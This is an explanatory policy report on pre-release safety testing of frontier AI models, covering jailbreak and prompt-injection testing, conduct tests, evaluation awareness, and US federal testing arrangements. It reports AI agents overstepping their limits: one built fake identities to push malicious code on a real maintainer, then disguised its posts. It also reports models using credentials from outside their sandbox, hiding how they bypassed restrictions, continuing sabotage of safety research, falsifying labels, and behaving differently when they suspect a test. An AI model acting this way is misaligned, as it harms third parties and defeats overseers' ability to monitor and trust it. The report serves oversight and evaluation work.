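If a model could help with a weapon, the risk depends on whether its safeguards block requests for that help. Safeguard tests measure two kinds of error. Testers send the model requests it should refuse and count how many it answers. They also send harmless requests that look similar, such as a nurse's question about a toxin, and count how many it blocks. The second count is needed because a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes both kinds of test, along with harder versions and tests that spread a request over a long conversation.

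The testing also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The testers adapt their attacks to what the model does, as real attackers would. This makes the test more demanding than a fixed list of bad requests, which a developer could train its model to recognise.

Published figures on false alarms are easier to find than figures on resistance. Anthropic stated, for example, that Fable 5 diverted under 5 percent of sessions, which counts every diversion, justified or not. The share of all sessions that were harmless but diverted must therefore also be below 5 percent. The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through.

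Even a good figure for resistance can mislead. Suppose Heron's filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests, and that someone tries 100 different phrasings, each with an independent 1 percent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance of success on later attempts, though Larkfield may reduce the overall chance by closing the account after the tenth. A success rate per request is therefore less informative than the time and skill a determined team needs to break the system.

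The most alarming result is a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on nearly any dangerous request. Once someone posts it online, people with no skill can use it. In February AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tester who finds one also has to check the quality of the answers, since some jailbreaks get past the filter but make the model less accurate, and incorrect instructions are much less dangerous.

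Some safeguards act on the model or the people around it rather than on requests. AISI tested one such safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. It found this effective and selective, but the effect may not last once someone trains the model further. AISI's testers also attack the systems that AI companies use to monitor their in-house models, and these systems matter most for conduct.

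### Conduct

Conduct is the hardest of these things to test. An evaluator can show that a model is able to break into a network by getting it to do so once, but showing that it won't means predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried. AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem and describes the existing methods as nascent.

Testers usually give the model an ordinary task, leave a password or a way round a rule within reach, and record how often the model uses it. AISI has put models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Anthropic also examines a model's internal workings, partly to find out whether it recognises a test without saying so.

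In November Anthropic reported on a test of this kind, run in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent is too small to mean much.

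These rates are useful mainly for comparing models. They do not predict how often a model would misbehave in normal use, because the testers built each scenario to elicit misbehaviour. A rate of 3 percent is also not obviously low. If Larkfield's staff gave Heron 1,000 tasks a day and only one in a hundred offered a similar opportunity to misbehave, a 3 percent rate would produce an incident about every three days.

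An average also doesn't show how serious the worst case was. In its system card, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model yet by essentially every measure, but warned that the model's rare lapses could be very concerning because it was so capable. The card includes cases in which the model concealed how it had got around a permission restriction, or that it had seen the answer to a problem. Evaluators should therefore report the worst incident as well as the rate, and treat even a single serious deception as cause for alarm.

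### When the test itself goes wrong

In July 2026, AISI was running a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access, both common practice, to learn what a capable attacker could do with the models. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

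AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change containing malicious code, and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages on the developer platform GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

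AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. The comparison is rough because some agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent.

Several facts make the incident somewhat less damning for the model. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by legitimate means, though some agents overstepped even with a correct prompt. Nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone, and AISI could not be sure when it understood that its targets were real. AISI later replayed the scenario to examine whether this knowledge mattered. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When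 asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Asking a model about right and wrong is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does.

Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents a few days earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A contractor's test environment had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks.

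A capability test can turn into a conduct test without warning, and the public can bear the risk. The strongest tests use a model without its filters in realistic conditions, which is also when an accident would do the most damage. AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun to add monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also studies this behaviour in simulations, where GPT-6 Astra carried out the same kind of unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate such agents safely. A state that requires outsiders to test frontier models would also need to set containment rules, because a hurried evaluator with a weak sandbox could cause the kind of incident the law is meant to prevent.

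### What the tests usually leave out

A model could pass all of these tests and still treat job applicants unfairly, reveal personal information or put people out of work. Release decisions seldom depend on such harms, though developers do test for some of them. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, for example, covers political bias, bias in answering questions, and users' wellbeing. Anthropic put those results in an appendix because it judged that they mattered less for a model that only a small number of partners would use.

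The legal definition of catastrophic risk is part of the reason. A law that counts only mass casualties or enormous damage from one incident gives developers no reason to test for a small unfairness repeated a million times, even if the total harm is large. Harms of this kind also depend more on how people use a model. Whether Heron discriminates in hiring depends on the employer's instructions, the applicants and what the employer does with the output, and an evaluator in June knows none of these. It makes more sense to test the finished hiring tool. For privacy, an evaluator can check whether Heron repeats personal details from its training data, but not what a customer will later do with the records it uploads.

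Tests before release are even less able to measure effects on jobs. AISI has run a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks, but a productivity gain could lead an employer either to cut staff or to take on more work. The outcome depends on wages, demand and how quickly firms change, and it takes years to become visible.

The case for including manipulation is stronger. AISI has run large experiments on how AI persuades people, and Anthropic asked outside testers to examine harmful manipulation, among other subjects. Manipulation can affect millions of people at once, and evaluators can measure it before release by comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation with the model. A law that defines catastrophe only by deaths and damage could still fail to cover it.

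## What can be learned in two weeks, a month or three months

Suppose the evaluator gets Heron on June 1 and Larkfield wants to launch on June 30. Some tests would be finished by the evening of June 1, and others would still be running in August. The slow tests take longer mostly because they depend on people. An evaluator can rent more computers to do more runs, but cannot make an expert think faster or a cell culture grow faster.

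### Which tests fit

An automated question set takes hours to run because a program scores the answers, and repeating it on each new version takes little extra work. AISI describes these sets as a common way to assess a model quickly. But leading models already score too high on several of the biology sets for those sets to measure further progress, so the fastest tests are often the least informative about the newest models.

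Agent tests, in which a model works through a long task with tools, take days to weeks. The runs can happen in parallel, but someone has to connect the model to the tools, work out why runs failed and check the successes for cheating. AISI built an automated monitor to find cheating in its cyber tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and still treats its counts of cheating as minimums. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, but a tester in a hurry who looked only at the score would have recorded just a failed task.

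Attacks on safeguards take longer as the safeguards improve. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. If the later figure was seven hours, another 40-fold increase would bring it to 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person. More testers or automated attacks would shorten this. But a two-week test could still end without a jailbreak, and that result wouldn't show whether a third week of testing would have found one.

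Exercises with experts can fit into a few weeks if the evaluator recruits the experts in advance. Anthropic ran one on Claude Mythos 5.2 with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

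Trials with novices take months. The laboratory biology trial gave participants eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis, so nobody could finish a similar trial of Heron in June. An evaluator could run the trial on an older model instead, but would then have to guess how much more the new one helps novices. Studies of a company's internal records are also slow. METR spent 11 weeks on one at Anthropic.

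On these timings, each longer window makes room for different kinds of evidence:

| Window | What an evaluator can finish | What probably won't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Question sets, existing agent tests, a first round of attacks on safeguards | Tests designed for this particular model |
| A month | Also some new test scenarios, an expert exercise and a retest after fixes | A novice trial |
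| Three months | Also a small novice trial or a study of company records | Anything that appears only in wide use |

### How long evaluators have had

Developers often don't disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures up to April 2026. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. In 2024, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview. In 2025, the documented times ranged from less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to three weeks with GPT-5, which METR first received four weeks before its release.

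The figures for 2026 show no more time for testing. They cover work by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and Apollo Research, which tests them for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the group's assessments, including one with three days of access to a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
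|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | AISI | None |

Access is voluntary, as the last row shows. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

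None of these evaluators had 20 business days, the time that AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes as often necessary for a substantially novel system. The European Union's code of practice gives the same period for most serious risks.

Short windows favour tests that the evaluator has already developed. Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, with the launch due on February 5. miclchen recounts that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Relying on existing tests is a serious limitation when models keep outgrowing them.

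Better access can make up for some of the missing time. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. A setup guide can save evaluators days of guesswork, and they can use the raw reasoning to help find out why a model did something odd. METR relied mainly on one strong task result, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher when it judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers.

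With a month and good access, an evaluator can look at more than one finished model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an exercise that ran from February 16 to March 16, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR published the report in May, about nine weeks after the exercise ended. If a 30-day window must also include writing the report and the developer's check for trade secrets, it leaves much less than 30 days for testing.

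### Why the first score is often too low

A model's first score on a capability test seldom shows the most the model can do, and AISI has measured how much elicitation can raise that score.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers ran the same cyber tasks with different limits on how many tokens a model could use. They summarised each model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Letting the strongest models work for longer, by raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, was enough to lift their estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

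About 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber challenges were solved only with a token limit of 10 million or more. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, with a limit below 30 million. An evaluator who set a lower limit would have reported, accurately but misleadingly, that no model completed it.

A low token limit affects results most on the longest tasks, because models need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. The dangerous tasks tend to be long. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones do, so a limit that was adequate last year may hide much of this year's progress. Among models from the past year, the upward trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than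 at 2.5 million. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of token limits 10 to 50 times higher than evaluators typically set.

More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help mainly where a model can check its own progress, for example by running code to see whether it works. It is now trying to establish how large a budget must be before a model's results stop improving. A score from a smaller budget is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

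In June, Heron's evaluator should therefore stop tests early where the score has settled and use the compute this saves on the long tasks where it is still climbing, rather than dividing compute evenly among all the tests. AISI has released a tool called optstop that automates a similar choice by continuing tests whose results are uncertain and ending those whose estimates are precise or stable enough.

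### What a clean record proves

Elicitation helps establish what a model can do. To assess a model's conduct, evaluators want evidence that it does not behave in certain ways, which takes a surprising number of runs.

Suppose the evaluator gives Heron n tasks in which it could misuse a password, and it never does. If Heron's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

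(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

If each run lasts four hours and the evaluator can do 200 at once, 300 runs use 6 hours of full capacity and 30,000 use 25 days. The same arithmetic gives the best possible result for any window, assuming the computers never stop and do nothing else:

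| Testing time | Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3,600 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 2 weeks | 16,800 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 30 days | 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 90 days | 108,000 | 1 in 36,000 |

Doubling the number of computers has the same effect as doubling the window, so these figures are a better argument for a large computing budget than for a long window. Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may not be reassuring for a popular product. If Heron's customers gave it a million tasks of this kind a day, that bound would still allow 100 failures a day.

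Very low failure rates occur in practice. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the lower rate, 300 runs would find no failures about 60 percent of the time, while at the higher rate seven runs would almost certainly find at least one.

The formula depends on several assumptions, all of which are hard to meet in real tests. One is that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Another is that the runs are independent. Thirty scenarios repeated ten times each make 300 runs, but if Heron always reacts to a scenario in the same way, the repeats add no information about new scenarios, and the bound is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

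The test tasks also have to resemble real use. Testers can't learn much about what Heron would do with a hospital's patient records from thirty thousand clean programming tasks, or from any number of additional ones. Heron also has to behave in the test as it would in real use, and this assumption has weakened the most in 2026.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model acts differently when this happens, conduct tests show little about how it usually behaves, just as police learn little about a driver's usual speed if the driver slows down on seeing their car.

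AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported the figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

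Anthropic tried to measure how often the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than just considering it, by examining the model's internal workings during an automated audit of its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43 percent of transcripts the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Readers of the system card therefore can't tell how far to discount the good results.

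Other researchers have changed a model's beliefs about the test to see how its behaviour changed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on transcripts in which a model had reasoned about being tested. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers deleted that reasoning and decreased when they inserted such reasoning into transcripts that lacked it. The effect was clear but partial, so awareness of being tested was not the only reason the model behaved well.

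A single sentence can be enough to change how some newer models behave in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude models that they were in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, this cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the difference between two successive versions is hard to dismiss.

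Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, working as agents, handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the correct purpose of the test moved the score substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved it substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, which suggests that some of them failed because they were trying to pass a different test.

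Evaluators can respond in several ways, though none fully solves the problem. The obvious one is to make tests more realistic, but an agent can pick up clues its testers left by accident. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was running. The agent worked out AISI's name and a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

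Evaluators can also check the model's reasoning for suspicions that it is being tested, but they will miss any it doesn't write down. Apollo found mentions of a possible alignment test in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. Evaluators can't tell from the transcripts alone whether Sol suspected a test less often or mentioned its suspicions less often. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals as well as its text.

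Another approach is to start the model partway through a harmful act and see whether it continues. AISI found no case in which the models it tested sabotaged safety research unprompted. It then put them in situations where sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. A short evaluation with only the unprompted test would have found no sabotage by any of the three.

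How evaluators interpret a failure also matters. A developer may argue that a model attacked someone only because it thought the target was imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reached that conclusion for invalid reasons. It recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that decides for invalid reasons that its victims are fake could do the same after release.

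Good behaviour is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's rate of falsified labels was low compared with its predecessor's, but the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, and Apollo Research could see its reasoning on only two of the three days. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### Is a short test still worth having?

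Testing usually reveals large jumps in ability quickly. If a model's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30 percent, the rate AISI observed for Mythos Preview in April, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of including at least one success. An evaluator with three days and a large enough token budget could have discovered that Mythos Preview was able to complete The Last Ones.

Frequent misconduct is also easy to find if the test gives the model an opportunity. Mythos 5 overstepped in about one in five runs in AISI's July tests. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90 percent chance of exposing the problem, so waiting three months would add little.

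A short test also leaves a dated record from someone outside the company. If Heron causes harm in October, investigators can look up what Larkfield knew in June. The record helps with later research too. METR's longer study of Anthropic included the early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR had examined in its pre-release evaluation, so readers can compare a quick judgement with one based on much more internal information.

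Critics reply that the record may do harm if people read too much into it. Larkfield could advertise Heron as independently tested after an evaluator had spent three days on it. Officials might then see less need to monitor the model after launch, and customers might connect it to systems they would otherwise have kept it away from. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that testing before release is necessary, but argues that it cannot be the main means of control. It would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing authorisation repeatedly. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, similarly recommends stronger safeguards after release and better access for outside evaluators.

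Passing a test is also meaningless if nobody has said in advance what would count as failing. Mowshowitz asked what kind of higher score would have put Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons.

The criticism of short tests is stronger for conduct than for capability. A successful attack on a simulated network proves that a model has an ability, however short the test was, but a few days of good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested prove very little. Without the short test, though, officials and customers would have only the developer's own account, which hardly protects them better against false confidence. The more sensible remedy is for evaluators to publish their time, token budget, number of runs and any signs that the model knew it was being tested along with the result, and to be free to call the result inconclusive, as Apollo did with Astra.

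Evaluators can also build on earlier tests. Apollo Research argued in October for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and have lasting access to its models. An evaluator who had tested Heron's earlier versions since February would already know Larkfield's tools and could spend June testing what had changed.

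## Federal testing and the thirty-day window

The federal government could be Heron's evaluator in June. It has had agreements to test frontier models since August 2024, and a June 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days of access before release. Both are voluntary, but the government can pressure a developer that refuses.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence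 (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI can evaluate models before public release, assess them again after launch and do related research. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and staff from other agencies may take part. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This matters for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where an evaluator could reveal a secret by sending a well-informed question to a company's ordinary servers.

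By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Voluntary testing therefore covered models that a law applying only at release would miss.

Forty evaluations in about 20 months is two a month, a lot for a body as small as CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even if CAISI had spent all of it on evaluations, each would have cost only about $400,000. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. One director lasted only days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

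CAISI has made little of this work public. The May announcement gives the number of evaluations but no findings. In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June. For American models that CAISI tests before release, outsiders depend largely on what the developers choose to disclose.

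### Levels of access

An agreement to test a model can give evaluators anything from the access an ordinary customer has to a place working inside the company. Each further level of access lets an evaluator find something the previous one would miss.

| Access | What an evaluator can find | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Weak safeguards and jailbreaks | Abilities that the model's refusals hide |
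| Queries to a version without safeguards | Dangerous capabilities | Why the model succeeded, failed or cheated |
| The model's raw reasoning | Written signs of cheating or of suspecting a test | Anything the model does not write down |
| Permission to train the model further | Abilities that prompts alone don't draw out | What happens inside the model as it answers |
| The weights | Internal signs that the model recognises a test | How the company uses and protects the model |
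| Company records and staff interviews | Past incidents, internal use, the pace of research | Whatever the company did not record or hand over |

The order isn't strict. A developer could give an evaluator access to its records without sharing any weights, and that would be the better choice for a question about the pace of research.

Access to weights carries the greatest risk for the developer. At two bytes per parameter, Heron's 400 billion active parameters would take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If Larkfield sent a copy to every evaluator, each one would be another target for thieves. Larkfield could instead let evaluators study the weights on its own premises, but then it could watch what they were testing, which would be a serious problem for classified work.

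NIST's announcement confirms that CAISI gets model versions without safeguards, but doesn't mention raw reasoning, further training, weights or company records. METR's study of Anthropic shows that a developer can share even its internal records when no law requires it.

### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The Trump administration at first emphasised speed over safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the administration was considering an order on cybersecurity and the preclearance of new models. Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws had alarmed officials, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

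A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 instead allows up to 30 days, and it adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult. Tech Policy Press points out that both versions ruled out mandatory licensing and preclearance, so neither would have let the government block a model.

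The shorter period probably rules out trials with novices and studies of a company's records, but it matters less for tests of hacking, the order's main concern.

### How the order works

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, with a threshold score, and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

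The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials, then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and is a "covered frontier model". The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems. Larkfield can estimate in advance whether Heron exceeds California's computation threshold, but it can't calculate Heron's score on a secret test. The framework therefore lets a developer ask the government about a model that is still under development. The order sets no deadline for the government to answer.

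If Heron is covered, Larkfield can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Larkfield and the government would together choose these organisations, which get the model early. Under the order, their purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, not when the public does. Suppose the three businesses due to receive Heron on June 10 are trusted partners. A full window would run from May 11 to June 10, and the public launch on June 30 would come 50 days after the government first got access. The order sets 30 days as a maximum but sets no minimum, so Larkfield could offer three days. The order also doesn't say how long the partners must have the model before everyone else.

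The order also doesn't specify what happens if testing shows that Heron is alarmingly capable. It expressly states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing a model. Officials could share their findings and ask Larkfield to wait, but the order gives them no power to make it do so.

The window makes more sense as a head start for defenders. Another part of the order creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If Heron discovers a weakness in hospital software, the hospital's supplier may be able to fix it before attackers can use Heron to find the same weakness. This approach works less well for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than a month.

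The arrangement also concentrates much authority in the NSA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It also objects that there are no public criteria for who can be a trusted partner.

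Secrecy has a purpose, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark. The Federation's proposal would largely preserve it. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add time, which could be a problem if its work had to fit into the same 30 days.

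### The June 12 export directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

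Public reports traced the letter to a jailbreak. An American company had told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the models' guardrails and gained unrestricted use of their ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. A longer testing window before release might have exposed the jailbreak. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, but it didn't prevent the shutdown.

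Commerce's first legal ground was its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Its second was a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented.

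The letter also assumed that sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply can amount to an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an unsettled question. Commerce itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

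The government lifted the directive in two steps. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners using Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30 it ended the directive altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The models had been under the directive for 18 days.

The letter is compatible with the promise in Trump's order not to create a licensing system. That promise covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law. The order therefore did not rule out the government ever requiring a licence for a model.

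### What has happened since August

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, and officials briefed companies on August 4. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The public has not seen the framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents based on accounts from people officials had briefed.

According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

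The limits on staff would partly address the danger of unmonitored internal use, but Larkfield's staff have been using Heron since April, and limits starting on May 11 would not cover the first few weeks. The limits would also reduce monitored everyday use, which can expose problems that tests miss, as it did with Mythos Preview.

Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall them after release. One possible justification is that most of the government's tools, such as trusted partners and staged access, suit models that stay on the developer's servers. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

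The framework's practical effect is difficult to judge. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, and the White House has kept the details private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished on September 10. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit. Unless a developer volunteers the information, outsiders can't tell which models the NSA has designated, how long testers had or whether any finding delayed a launch.

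Control over testing has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that critics fear political influence over the centre's findings, while others think proximity to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen. CAISI's silence about its methods and results matters partly because publishing them would give outsiders some chance of noticing interference.

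### Proposals in Congress

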